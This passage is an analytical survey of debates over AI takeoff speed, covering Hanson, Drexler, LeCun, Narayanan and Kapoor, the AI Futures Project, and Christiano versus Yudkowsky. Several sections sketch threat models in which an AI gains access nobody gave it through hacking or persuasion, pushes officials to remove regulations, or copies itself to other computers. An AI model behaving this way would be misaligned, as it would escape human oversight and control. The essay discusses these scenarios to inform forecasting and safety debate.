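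Two changes accounted for most of this. The switch from the LSTM, an older kind of network, to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, gave a 352-fold saving. A better balance between the size of a model and the amount of text it learns from gave a 3.7-fold saving. Together they multiply to about 1,300, which leaves a factor of only 2.6 for everything else on the list.

This is much lumpier than Hanson's account suggests. The extrapolation is long, since the largest models in the experiments had fewer than 30 million parameters. An earlier estimate also put the total saving at 22,000-fold, which leaves a factor of about six or seven unexplained, and that remainder might consist of many small improvements. Even so, one innovation seems to have mattered far more than any other.

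Yet the transformer did not cause a sudden jump of that size, because its advantage depends on scale. In the experiments, it needed about an eighth as much computing as an LSTM to reach a modest level of performance, and a twenty-ninth as much to reach a better one. Gundlach and colleagues estimate a 77-fold saving at the scale of 2017 models. The full 352-fold saving came only as developers bought more computers. And because the Google researchers who invented the transformer published it, every other team could use it. So even if Hanson is wrong that most of the value lies in small innovations, he may still be right that no single project will leave the others behind.

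### Hanson's takeoff

Hanson argues that how much warning people will get depends largely on how lumpy progress is. If AGI will come from a single discovery with an average wait of 200 years, there is a 0.5% chance that someone will make it next year. Hanson agrees that this chance would justify preparing now. But if AGI needs thousands of small advances and researchers have made only half of them, they almost certainly won't make the other half by next year. This reasoning depends on an accurate estimate of how much remains to be done, and Hanson's estimate was probably far too high.

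In a passage that *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes, Hanson expects machine intelligence to bring rapid growth after a transition of roughly a decade. He says the world economy may then double every few months, compared with about every fifteen years now.

### Drexler's services

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) describes the separate abilities as services that people or other programs can call on. A translation service, for example, might contain more knowledge of psychology, history and engineering than any human has, because that knowledge helps it translate well, but it would use the knowledge only to translate. On this model, general intelligence is the whole growing set of services, including the service of creating new ones.

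If a law firm wants a program that checks leases and none exists, one service works out what the firm needs and asks about anything unclear. Others propose a design, build the program and test it. Once the lease checker is in use, another service watches for mistakes and arranges upgrades. Together these services can meet almost any request, though no single one can do everything or has any reason to pursue plans of its own.

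Drexler separates the ability to learn from the ability to do a task. An intelligent machine need not learn on the job, though we tend to assume it would because people do. A developer of self-driving cars, for example, can collect the experience of a whole fleet, perhaps millions of miles a day, train a new driving program on it and install the result in cars that do no learning themselves. Even a perfectly general learner would know only what it had enough time and data to learn.

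Drexler's model allows for a very fast takeoff. He reasons that AI will gradually speed up every human task, including those involved in AI research, and so will gradually speed up the research itself. Recursive self-improvement then takes place across many tools and laboratories, without any system having to rewrite itself. He thinks that research on basic methods could run quickly with little human guidance, while products for use in the world would need much more of it.

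People would get some warning, because they could watch how much of AI research had been automated. Highly capable services would also exist before any AGI acting as a single agent, and some of them could help keep such an agent under control. Drexler warns that the same services could help people build a dangerous agent, or help malicious people in other ways.

### Whether services would stay separate

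Hanson argues from the size of innovations and Drexler from the size of tasks. In *How Lumpy AI Services?* (Overcoming Bias, 2019), Hanson compares Drexler's question to the one economists ask about when a company should make something itself and when it should buy it. A carmaker might design its own engines, because the engine and the car have to change together, but buy its tyres, because it can easily describe what it wants in a contract. AI would remain a collection of services if most tasks can be separated and specified as easily as tyres.

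Hanson quotes several critics who think many tasks are more like engines. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah agreed that services would come first, but expected a single agent to outperform them at most tasks once someone could build one. Shah expected this because developers in computer vision and language had got better results by training one system on the whole job than by joining separate parts. Another reviewer, Peter McCluskey, considered a project to cure cancer. If people had to check each subtask before the next service began, the cure might come hours or months later than if one agent ran the whole project. McCluskey was unsure whether such a delay would give people a strong reason to use the agent, but found the example unsettling.

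Another critic argued that combining services to do something new would require a broad understanding of the world. This is a serious problem for Drexler, because the service that creates new services must be able to understand whatever a customer asks for, in any field. It would have much of what other people mean by general intelligence, even if it only built lease checkers and translators.

Hanson replies that people have made similar mistakes before. Marx and Engels expected a few giant firms to take over the economy, and beginners in software overestimate how easy it is to build a large program without dividing it into parts. He also notes that the best machine learning systems already have a lot of internal structure.

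Developments since 2019 partly support Shah's view. One language model can now translate, interpret a vague request and write the program requested, tasks that Drexler listed as separate services. But Drexler was right that developers would still train a system first and then release a finished version.

### LeCun, Hassabis and human generality

Yann LeCun rejects the idea of general intelligence. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, he argued on a podcast in 2025 that people use the term to mean human-level intelligence, although human intelligence is highly specialised. He said our sense that we are general is an illusion. His example was chess, which humans play badly compared with computers because we can't hold enough possible moves in memory.

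Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied in December 2025 that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some extent. But he said the human brain is approximately a Turing machine, an idealised computer that can carry out any calculation given enough time and memory, so it could in principle learn anything computable. He also found it amazing that brains that evolved for hunting and gathering had invented chess, science and the Boeing 747.

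LeCun and three co-authors answered in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026). They argue that real brains can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems because their time, memory and attention are limited. This would be true even if brains were roughly Turing machines, which they doubt. They say that even Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the best human chess player ever, is good at chess only by human standards, since it is not very hard to write a program that beats him. Evolution made us good at the things our ancestors needed, such as walking and seeing, which feel easy to us but are hard for machines.

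The argument from Turing machines is weak, as they suggest. A cheap laptop can also run almost any program, given enough time and memory, but this does not make it intelligent, because someone still has to find the right program. Hassabis's point about chess and the 747 is much better. Like Yudkowsky and Soares's point about skyscrapers and moon rockets, it concerns things people have done with brains that did not evolve to do them. Hanson would give much of the credit to culture, but a brain that can absorb so much culture is still general in an important sense.

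### The no-free-lunch theorem

Goldfeder and colleagues also use a mathematical result, the no-free-lunch theorem, to argue that no AI can be truly general. One version, which David Wolpert proved in 1996, concerns problems with two possible answers, such as rain or no rain. A learner sees the answers for some of a fixed set of cases and guesses the rest. Averaged over every possible way of assigning answers to the cases, with each way given equal weight, every learner gets exactly 50% of the unseen cases right.

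For example, suppose a forecaster knows Monday's and Tuesday's weather and has to predict Wednesday's. There are eight possible sequences. One method predicts that Wednesday will be the same as Tuesday, and the other predicts the opposite.

| Monday | Tuesday | Wednesday | "Same as Tuesday" | "Opposite of Tuesday" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | Rain | Rain | Right | Wrong |
| Rain | Rain | Dry | Wrong | Right |
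| Rain | Dry | Rain | Wrong | Right |
| Rain | Dry | Dry | Right | Wrong |
| Dry | Rain | Rain | Right | Wrong |
| Dry | Rain | Dry | Wrong | Right |
| Dry | Dry | Rain | Wrong | Right |
| Dry | Dry | Dry | Right | Wrong |

Each method is right in four of the eight sequences. No method can do better, because whatever happened on Monday and Tuesday, Wednesday is wet in one of the two remaining sequences and dry in the other.

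In real places, however, the eight sequences are not equally common. If Wednesday's weather matches Tuesday's three times out of four, the first method is right 75% of the time and the second only 25%. The theorem still holds, but it averages over hypothetical climates, most of which forecasters will never encounter.

In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023), Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues argue that the same is true of nearly all the problems we care about. They measure how simple a dataset is by the length of the shortest program that can produce it. Almost all possible datasets are like long lists of coin flips, which no program much shorter than the list itself can produce. At most about one string of ones and zeros in 500,000 can be shortened by 20 digits or more. But real data are usually easy to compress because they contain patterns. A learner that prefers simple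 patterns can therefore do well on many seemingly unrelated problems.

In one experiment, the researchers turned tables of data, including records for predicting airline delays, into pictures with one pixel for each number. They then trained a network designed for photographs on these pictures, and it made good predictions even though the tables had no visual structure. In another experiment, they combined a network that did well on small collections of images with one that did well on large collections, and set the combination to prefer the simpler network where possible. The combined system did well on both small and large collections.

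So the theorem does not support the conclusion that Goldfeder and colleagues draw from it. It shows that no learner can be best at every possible problem, but specialists also average 50% over all possible problems, so it gives them no advantage. A specialist succeeds when its assumptions suit its task, and a general system can succeed at many tasks if one set of assumptions suits them all. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) notes that taking the theorem's premise seriously would make any general kind of learning futile, which contradicts our experience.

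The same answer applies to their claim that humans can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. This is true, but most of the problems humans can't handle are like predicting coin flips, and being bad at those is no disadvantage.

Many definitions of AGI cover only the tasks that people can do, or only those they are paid to do. Goldfeder and colleagues agree that a system could meet these definitions, but they object to calling it general. Their objection is about the word, and an AI with that range could transform the economy whatever people called it.

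### Finite resources

Goldfeder and colleagues have a better argument that doesn't need the theorem. A developer with a limited supply of energy can use all of it on one task or divide it among many, leaving less for each as the number of tasks grows. They expect an AI that both predicts how proteins fold and folds laundry to be worse at the protein task than a specialist such as AlphaFold.

Whether this is right depends on how much the tasks have in common. Suppose a company has 1,000 units of computing to use on ten tasks, and each task needs 80 units of training in shared basics, such as language and arithmetic. If the company builds ten specialists with 100 units each, every specialist has 20 units left for its own task. If it builds one general system, it trains the basics only once and has 920 units left, or 92 for each task. A company that cared about only one task would still do best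 to use all its computing on that task.

Goldfeder and colleagues point out that training on one task can also make a system worse at another. If this interference is large enough, the ten specialists will be better. Developers can reduce it by building one model with many specialised parts and sending each input to the parts that suit it. Goldfeder and colleagues count such models as evidence for specialisation. But whoever owns such a model has all its abilities together, which is what matters for the capability gap.

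### The case that AI is already general

Others think that general intelligence is real and that AI already has it. Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks of the University of California San Diego argued this in *Nature* in 2026. According to Erika Johnson's article for the university, they define general intelligence by breadth and depth, meaning strong performance in each of many areas, such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning. They don't require perfection or mastery of everything, since no human has either. They also don't require a body, and give the example of the physicist Stephen Hawking, who communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech.

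Chen and co-authors describe three levels of evidence for general intelligence. The first is ordinary conversation, at the level of a Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass as human. In one such test in 2025, judges choosing between OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and a real person took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time. The second level is expert work, such as winning gold medals in academic olympiads and solving doctoral problems in several fields. The third is revolutionary scientific discovery, which few people ever achieve. They judged that the leading models had reached the first two levels, and they argue that we credit individual humans with general intelligence on no better evidence.

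A philosopher's reply, *Turing cycles* (2026), objects that they slip from "general intelligence" to "artificial general intelligence". A system could have a wide range of abilities and still fail to match people at most mental tasks, for example because it can't learn a new job over several months. Oriol Vinyals, who helps lead Google's work on its Gemini models, takes a similar position in The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity "in the foothills of the singularity"* (May 2026). He said he would probably have called today's models AGI if he had seen them seven years earlier, but that they still lacked the ability to learn from experience. Hassabis defends generality, but he also thought AGI had not yet arrived. In January 2026, according to Fortune (2026), he gave it a 50% chance of arriving within the decade, though not through models built exactly like today's.

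Before Chen, the AI researchers Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig made a similar case in a 2023 Noema essay, *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*. They compare language models to ENIAC, the 1945 machine now recognised as the first general-purpose electronic computer. ENIAC was slow and unreliable by modern standards, but people could program it to do many different things, and later computers mostly did the same things better. If language models are like ENIAC, generality arrived while AI was still weak, and most of its effects will come from later improvements.

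Language models became general over several years, and the world economy did not start doubling every year. This would count against the idea that general intelligence has rapid effects as soon as it arrives. Yudkowsky can reply, as he did about GPT-3, that this kind of generality is too shallow and that the threshold is still ahead.

### Learning quickly as a kind of generality

Goldfeder and colleagues want AI researchers to replace AGI with a different goal, "superhuman adaptable intelligence". Such a system could learn to outdo humans at any task humans can do, and could also learn useful tasks that humans can't. They would measure progress by how quickly a system learns new skills, because the list of skills worth testing is endless. They doubt that one design will be enough, and expect such a system to combine several specialised parts.

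But many people would call this general intelligence. The AI researcher François Chollet defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills, and Goldfeder and colleagues say their definition is closest to his, though they object to calling it general. The Decoder reports that LeCun made a similar point in May 2026, saying that people show intelligence when they solve a new problem without training for it. The usual argument for general intelligence in humans also starts from our capacity to learn new fields. So LeCun and Yudkowsky disagree about whether to call humans general, but both think an AI's ability to learn unfamiliar things matters more than the skills it already has.

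The goal Goldfeder and colleagues propose suggests how a fast takeoff could happen, though they don't forecast takeoff speed. Suppose an economy has 100 kinds of office job, and an AI learns them one after another. Learning them all would take 25 years if each job took three months, but a little over three months if each took a day. A single improvement in learning speed would affect every job, even if the AI specialised in each one as it learned it.

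Whether people would see this coming depends on how AI's learning speed improves. If it improves gradually, AI will need weeks to learn a new job before it needs only days, and anyone measuring this will have some warning. If a new method cuts the time from months to a day, the result will look much like the threshold Yudkowsky expects.

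## The view that AI is a general-purpose technology like steam or electricity

Even an AI that could learn any office job in a day would not be doing every office job a month later. Employers would first have to give it access to their records, decide who checks its work and agree on who is liable for its mistakes. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think that steps like these will set the pace of change, however fast the models improve. They expect AI to transform the economy as thoroughly as electricity did, but over decades. Their view doesn't depend on whether general intelligence is one thing or many, because it concerns what happens after a capable system exists.

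### Why the benefits come late

Bresnahan and Trajtenberg found that general-purpose technologies make research in other industries more productive, which helps explain the delay. An electric motor is no use to a dairy farmer until someone invents a milking machine. Once such machines exist, a better motor is worth more, so engineers improve the motor, which makes further machines possible. This loop can run for decades, but it starts slowly because motor makers are reluctant to invest while there are few machines to drive, and machine makers are reluctant while motors are weak and expensive.

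Early versions of the technology may also be poor. James Watt patented an improved steam engine in 1769, but in *Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (2004), the economic historian Nicholas Crafts estimated that steam added little to British growth before 1830. It had its greatest effect about a century after Watt's invention, when engines began to use high-pressure steam, so part of the delay came from the limits of the early engines. If AI models improve much faster than steam engines did, this part of the delay could be short.

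The label "general-purpose technology" covers inventions of very different importance. The economic historians David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, noted that other scholars' lists of such technologies included lasers, the waterwheel and even the factory system. They suspected that history had not been long enough for so many separate revolutions. Calling AI a general-purpose technology doesn't tell us whether it will be as important as electricity or only as important as the laser.

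### Electric motors in American factories

Thomas Edison began selling electric power in 1882, and factories probably first used electricity to drive machinery the next year, according to Devine's *From Shafts to Wires* (1983). In most factories then, a single steam engine or water wheel turned long metal shafts hung from the ceilings. Leather belts connected the shafts to the machines, which had to stand in rows beneath them. Every shaft turned all day, even if only one machine was in use, and a breakdown could stop the whole factory.

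At first, owners replaced the engine with a motor and kept the shafts. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, in 1895, one motor drove 1,200 looms in this way. Later, owners gave each group of machines its own motor and short shaft. Finally, they put a separate motor on each machine and removed the shafts. They could then use lighter, single-storey buildings, arrange the machines in the order the work required, and alter one department without stopping the others.

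Steam still supplied about 80% of the power for machinery around 1900. Electricity's share passed 50% by 1919 and reached 78% in 1929. The table uses Devine's figures to show the productivity of American manufacturing over the same period, with 1879 set at 100.

| Year | Output per hour of work | Output per unit of capital |
|---|---|---|
| 1879 | 100 | 100 |
| 1899 | 146 | 70 |
| 1909 | 167 | 59 |
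| 1919 | 187 | 49 |
| 1929 | 322 | 75 |

Output per hour rose by 28% in the twenty years before 1919 and by 72% in the ten years after. Output per unit of capital, which had been falling for decades, rose by half in that later decade. David and Wright found that productivity growth sped up in 13 of 14 major industry groups, which suggests a common cause. According to History News Network, power stations had been running in New York and London for about two decades by 1900, with little sign that they were making business more efficient.

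David and Wright explain the delay partly by the old factories, whose shafts and belts still worked, so replacing them did not pay. Electricity also stayed expensive until about 1914–17, when large regional power stations brought the price down. Electricity was not the only cause of the boom of the 1920s. Mass immigration from Europe had ended, and after 1920 industrial wages were 50% to 70% higher, relative to prices, than ten years earlier, so employers had a strong reason to get more from each worker. David's *Computer and Dynamo* used the history of electric power to explain the disappointing effect of computers on productivity in his own time.

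Fiszbein, Lafortune and colleagues (2020) challenge part of this account in *Powering Up Productivity*, a study of American industries by county from 1890 to 1940. They compared industries that needed a lot of power with those that needed little, both near early hydroelectric plants, where electricity was cheap, and farther away. Near the plants, productivity in the industries that needed a lot of power began to pull ahead as soon as electricity arrived. Within ten years, those factories had also changed their equipment and their mix of workers. The gains were slow nationally because most places had no cheap power.

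If Fiszbein and colleagues are right, factory owners spent much of those four decades waiting for affordable electricity, and could reorganise fairly quickly once they had it. AI users don't have to wait like this, because anyone with an internet connection can try a new model on the day its developer releases it. In that case, the history of electricity is much weaker evidence for the prediction that AI will take decades.

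### Invention, products and adoption

Narayanan and Kapoor set out their position in an April 2025 essay, *AI as Normal Technology*. They use "normal" to mean that AI will affect society the way earlier technologies did, through products that people gradually learn to use. They don't mean that AI will be minor, since they consider electricity normal too.

*AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan's slides from a World Bank conference, divides this process into four stages. Researchers develop better methods, companies build products from them, early users try the products, and eventually whole organisations adapt. In software, language models came first, then coding agents, and programmers are now learning how to supervise those agents. In the final stage, each team might have its own custom software instead of sharing one program with billions of people, though Narayanan calls this speculation.

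In a July 2026 talk to machine learning researchers, AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), he said that adaptation takes decades and had barely started even in software. He cited factories, where it took about 40 years to work out how to use electricity well, and also gave reasons specific to AI.

One is reliability. Suppose an AI agent gets 70% of a company's tasks right. If it always succeeds at the same tasks, the company can give it those and have people do the rest. If it fails unpredictably on three attempts in ten, somebody has to check everything. Narayanan's team tested models that three leading companies had released over about two years. Their accuracy rose dramatically in that time, but their reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points.

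Another reason is that AI may speed up only part of a job. Narayanan estimates that coding and debugging were perhaps a third of a software engineer's work, and the rest was deciding what to build and taking responsibility for the result. If a project takes 30 days, 10 of them for coding, and AI makes coding ten times faster, the project still takes 21 days. He adds that cheaper work can increase demand. Translators, for example, have kept their jobs, though AI nearly matched them almost a decade ago.

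### Why AGI would not be a milestone

In May 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor published an essay in their newsletter, then called AI Snake Oil, against comparing AGI to the atomic bomb. They argue that the bomb was a sensible goal for the Manhattan Project because the explosion made it obvious whether the bomb had worked, and because it had an immediate impact on the war and world politics. They expect neither to be true of AGI.

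Narayanan and Kapoor used the example of o3, a model OpenAI had just released. Some well-known commentators called it AGI, while others saw only a slight improvement. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a more competent version that can find any web page and run any program. If asked to play chess, it would download a chess engine and beat everyone. It would meet some definitions of AGI but still fail badly at many ordinary tasks.

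They also object to OpenAI's 2018 definition of AGI, which requires a system to outperform people at most economically valuable work. However capable an AI is, it can't do all of a medical researcher's job unless society lets it run large experiments on people. So nobody could establish in a laboratory that a system met the definition, and people might only be able to tell in hindsight.

This is a good argument against treating a company's announcement of AGI as important news, but a weaker one against the existence of a threshold. Fermi's pile would have become critical at the same layer even if physicists had disagreed about what to call it, and an AI could likewise gain dangerous abilities regardless of how people define AGI.

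Narayanan and Kapoor address danger more directly in a separate argument. They distinguish a system's capability, which is how well it solves the tasks it gets, from its power, which is its ability to change the world around it. A bank's AI might be able to move money between accounts, but the bank decides whether it can send a transfer without a signature. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that people can keep control at any level of capability, and that businesses will usually want to, with regulation to help.

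However, people don't always choose how much power a system has. An AI that is very good at hacking can get access that nobody gave it, and a very persuasive one can talk someone into signing the transfer. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI won't be much better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. If they are wrong, a more capable AI could gain power that nobody had approved.

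### Which countries benefit

Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect the first country with AGI to dominate the others. They think governments can't keep the important ideas secret, because hundreds of thousands of people work on AI, mostly in private companies. They say this is why many analysts were surprised in early 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek nearly caught up with American developers. They estimated that Chinese companies were then at most six to twelve months behind.

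They think adoption matters more than invention, and rely on the political scientist Jeffrey Ding. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), Ding argues that countries gain a lasting economic lead by spreading a general-purpose technology through many industries. In the late nineteenth century, Germany was ahead in chemistry, but the United States trained more of the mechanical engineers who could put new machinery to use across industries, and its economy gained more. According to AI Snake Oil, the American advantage in AI likewise comes from cloud computing, digital record-keeping and a trained workforce, and China is well behind in all three.

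Evidence since then supports the claim that AI spreads quickly. The best Chinese models are still only months behind the best American ones, whereas the Soviet Union needed four years to match the first atomic bomb. In November 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot let anyone download its leading model, Kimi K3.1 Pro.

But Chinese developers have partly caught up by training their models on the outputs of American ones. In *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (November 2026), Reuters quotes an unnamed US official saying Washington considers this the main reason the gap has narrowed, though two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Rivals can only do this with a model they can use, so a company that kept its best system for its own researchers would be harder to copy this way.

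Ding's argument is also about economic growth, which takes decades to change the balance of power between countries. A government that wants to disable a rival's missiles needs one working system and a few people to run it, and it can have both before its factories and hospitals have adopted AI. Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly exclude military AI from their analysis, so they do not address the fear that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang describe in *Superintelligence Strategy*.

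### The reply from the AI Futures Project

The AI Futures Project is a forecasting group known for *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI takes over AI research and rapidly becomes superintelligent. The group answered Narayanan and Kapoor later that year in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*.

Its first objection is that Narayanan and Kapoor looked at the most cautious users, when the speed of adoption depends on the boldest. They reviewed about 50 uses of machine learning to predict how individuals will behave, such as whether a prisoner will reoffend, and found that most relied on decades-old statistical methods. They also cited hospital software for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software did well in its maker's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in practice.

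The AI Futures Project replies that such programs needed committees, contracts and training courses, whereas a doctor can just open ChatGPT. It cites a study in which 76% of doctors said they used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in one year. Many used it without their employer's approval.

Narayanan and Kapoor answered in AI as Normal Technology that most work in high-risk professions is not itself risky. They pointed to an American Medical Association survey in which most doctors used AI, including to type up dictated notes, but only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. They think even an unreliable system is sensible to use for second opinions, because it looks for mistakes and the doctor still makes the decision.

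All these surveys are now old, but they show that individuals can adopt AI without waiting for their institutions, which nobody could do with electric power in 1890. None of them shows that doctors or lawyers have handed important decisions to AI.

The group also argues that AI can help with its own adoption. An AI can explain itself to a new user, write the software that connects it to a company's records and help plan a new production line, whereas a motor could not redesign the factory around it. The AI Futures Project compares AI to a new assistant whom a lawyer can consult immediately. It expects a superintelligent AI to go further, for example by influencing officials to remove regulations that slow it down.

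Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI will get better at technical work, but say that the main obstacles to adoption are outside that work. A new medicine may need trials on thousands of patients over 10 to 15 years, and AI can't make patients' bodies respond sooner. It could still shorten the delay somewhat by choosing better drugs to test and filling in forms faster. So the effect probably differs a great deal between industries. AI can remove most of the obstacles to adoption in a software company, but far fewer in a hospital.

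The two sides also disagree about how fast AI can learn from experience. Narayanan and Kapoor note that self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop, because engineers could not safely let the cars practise on public roads while they still drove badly. The AI Futures Project points out that some teenagers drive passably after 10 or 20 hours, so an AI that learned as efficiently would need far less practice than self-driving cars did. A commenter suggested that people may also be helped by existing brain circuits, such as those that make the small adjustments needed to stand upright, which an AI might lack.

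For similar reasons, the group sees no cause to think that human performance is near the limit in fields such as forecasting, where people have improved since the 1980s. Its remaining objections are about policy. It thinks monitoring and restricting AI will work for systems near human level but not for much smarter ones, that uncertainty about a catastrophe doesn't justify ignoring it, and that a danger 25 or 50 years away would still be worth preparing for now.

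The AI Futures Project agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor that AI's role in AI research will grow gradually. Its forecasts contain no discontinuity, though the curve becomes extremely steep.

In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the commentator oliviahelens raises another objection, arguing that slow adoption is a result of how institutions work and is little evidence about the technology they are adopting. She also thinks that smartphones and social media, which spread in years, are better precedents than electricity. Those precedents may be a better guide to how fast people start using AI than to how fast companies reorganise around it.

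### What the figures measure

Use of AI has grown quickly. ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users in 2023 and, according to Tech.eu, more than 800 million in October 2025. In September 2026, OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in *DevDay 2026 Recap*. By comparison, Devine records that in late 1886, three years after electricity probably first drove factory machinery, the leading maker of larger motors had 250 of them running in American cities.

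But the number of users doesn't show how much they use AI or what for. Narayanan and Kapoor observe in AI as Normal Technology that for almost a year after OpenAI released its "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1% of users chose them on a given day. In an American survey from August 2024, 40% of adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. The researchers estimated that this raised labour productivity by 0.125% to 0.875%.

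Both ends of that range imply that an hour of work with AI produces about 25% more than an hour without it. At that rate, workers would have to use AI for 40% of all working hours to raise productivity by 10%. A company can therefore sign up every employee and see hardly any effect on productivity if each of them uses AI for only a few minutes a day.

Revenue is a better measure of how heavily people use AI, because heavy users usually pay more. Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, about twelve times as much as a year earlier, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. This makes it unlikely that most customers are only experimenting. But revenue measures use rather than productivity, since a customer can spend a lot on AI and get no more done. And even if all of Anthropic's customers were American, its revenue would be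 only about 0.2% of what the United States produces in a quarter.

In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026), the economist Jason Furman called the signs of actual productivity gains from AI "debatable and not large". He estimated that building data centres had raised US output by about 0.3%, or about 0.6% with the accompanying stock market boom. These figures measure spending on AI and its effects on demand, so they would be the same even if the data centres never proved useful.

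Employment has changed little so far. US unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, though hiring had stalled and the number of jobs fell by 6,000, according to HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs*. Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026) reports that Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs since May 2023 that companies had blamed on AI, or about 5,000 a month in a country with more than 150 million workers. Goldman also estimated that data centres had added 319,000 construction jobs above the usual trend.

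The layoff count could be too high or too low. Narayanan says that every company his team examined was under financial pressure and found AI a convenient excuse. But the count also leaves out firms that use AI to avoid hiring. Employment is also a poor guide to productivity, because workers who produce more may keep their jobs if customers buy more.

So people have taken up AI much faster than they took up electricity, and the economy has so far gained little. Narayanan and Kapoor would expect this. But ChatGPT is only four years old, and the AI Futures Project doesn't predict a large effect on productivity this early either, because it expects the main change to come after AI has automated AI research. The figures are stronger evidence against the view that a system as general as today's would transform the economy as soon as it appeared.

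### A fast jump inside a laboratory

AI could progress very fast inside one company even if the wider economy adopts it slowly. Most of the obstacles that Narayanan and Kapoor describe are weak in an AI laboratory. Its staff are experts in using AI, they can install a new model the day it is ready, and few regulations limit how they use it for research. AI already writes most of the code at the leading laboratories. If it also did nearly all of their research, a company could develop several generations of AI before hospitals had decided whether to buy the first.

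Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that self-improvement would go very far, because laboratories have limited computing power, some abilities may require data from the real world, and researchers tend to crowd around popular ideas. *At a glance* lists their August 2026 essay, in which they concluded from two case studies that AI agents could not yet do open-ended AI research. In AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan expects self-improvement to help most where a computer can check the result, for example in making models faster. He adds that even a laboratory that succeeded would not suddenly put everyone out of work.

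He is probably right about jobs, but people fear more from a takeoff than losing their jobs. In Yudkowsky's scenario, the AI does its damage before the economy has time to adopt it, and an AI that can copy itself to other computers doesn't need customers in order to spread. A government could also use a secret system against its rivals long before any business had access to it. The history of electric motors can't rule out either case, since motors ran only when their owners wanted to use them.

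Narayanan and Kapoor partly concede this. They wrote in AI Snake Oil that they could be wrong about recursive self-improvement, and that it might have some sudden effects even if AI spread slowly through the economy. In his 2026 talk, Narayanan said their approach was correct "unless and until" such a break occurs. They therefore want early warning systems that detect self-improvement itself, because a company could achieve it without having anything it would call AGI.

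## The view that weaker systems come first, and the record of earlier technologies

Even if an AI began to improve itself inside one company, the weaker systems before it might already have given people outside some warning. Christiano expects those systems to be impossible to overlook. He agrees with Yudkowsky that general intelligence is real and that AI will eventually change the world extremely fast. But he thinks very powerful AI will arrive before incredibly powerful AI, probably by years, and will have transformed the economy before the stronger systems appear.

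### The argument from slightly worse versions

In his 2018 essay on takeoff, Christiano argued that when people can build something, they could usually have built a slightly worse version sooner, and that competition gives them a reason to do so. If a company could raise $20 billion to train an AI able to take over the world, someone could probably have raised $10 billion six months earlier for an AI that could transform the economy but not take over the world. That earlier system would earn six months of enormous profits, so Christiano expects someone to build it first.

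The last stage can still be fast under this argument. When Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) debated the essay online, Christiano described a point at which AI makes the whole field of AI research move twice as fast. The next doubling might take six months, the one after that three, and so on. If each doubling took half as long as the one before, ten more would fit into a year (6 + 3 + 1.5 + … months) and make research another thousand times faster. Something would presumably stop the process before then, but research could speed up a great deal first.

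Christiano rejects the idea that this could begin without weaker systems coming first. He argued that AI should overtake human researchers when it improves AI about as fast as they do, which would mean doubling its usefulness in roughly a year. It would be strange if AI contributed almost nothing until it could double its abilities in ten seconds.

Yudkowsky asked what would happen if AI sped up every part of research except the journal editors. Christiano replied that he meant the output of the whole field, including all its real delays, and that if human gatekeepers held it back forever, his prediction would be wrong. He added that a sudden takeoff would become very likely if people refused to use AI for AI research, for reasons unrelated to its ability, and then one day changed their minds.

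### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky accepts that a slightly weaker system will always come first, just as an almost-critical nuclear pile existed in Chicago an hour before the critical one. But he denies that the weaker system must come early enough, or do enough, to matter. The Wright brothers built prototypes before their 1903 Flyer, but none that flew 80% slower. No one launched a cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin that used 95% of its ideas and handled a tenth as many transactions.

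Christiano's argument assumes that small improvements in technology produce small improvements in ability, and that these produce small changes in the world. Yudkowsky thinks that either step can fail. His main example of the first step failing is the comparison between chimpanzees and humans. The second can fail because of laws and institutions. He pointed out in 2021 that scientists could already design a vaccine in a day, so an AI that designed one in an hour would save very little time, since most of the delay came after the design.

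Yudkowsky therefore expects weaker AI to meet much the same obstacles that Narayanan and Kapoor describe. They expect slow adoption to make change gradual, while he expects it to keep economic statistics looking normal until an AI can act without anyone's permission. Christiano replies that between AI that is adopted slowly and AI that is adopted quickly, there will be AI that is adopted at an intermediate speed.

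Yudkowsky's examples are better evidence for thresholds in ability than for sudden effects. The first aeroplanes flew only hundreds of feet, and nobody flew nonstop across the Atlantic until 1919. Bitcoin had few users in its early years. In both cases the first working version was weak, and people had years to watch it improve. AI would be different only if the first version were already powerful or its developers could improve it in weeks. They might be able to, because they can run an existing design on far more computers, which the Wright brothers could not do with an aeroplane.

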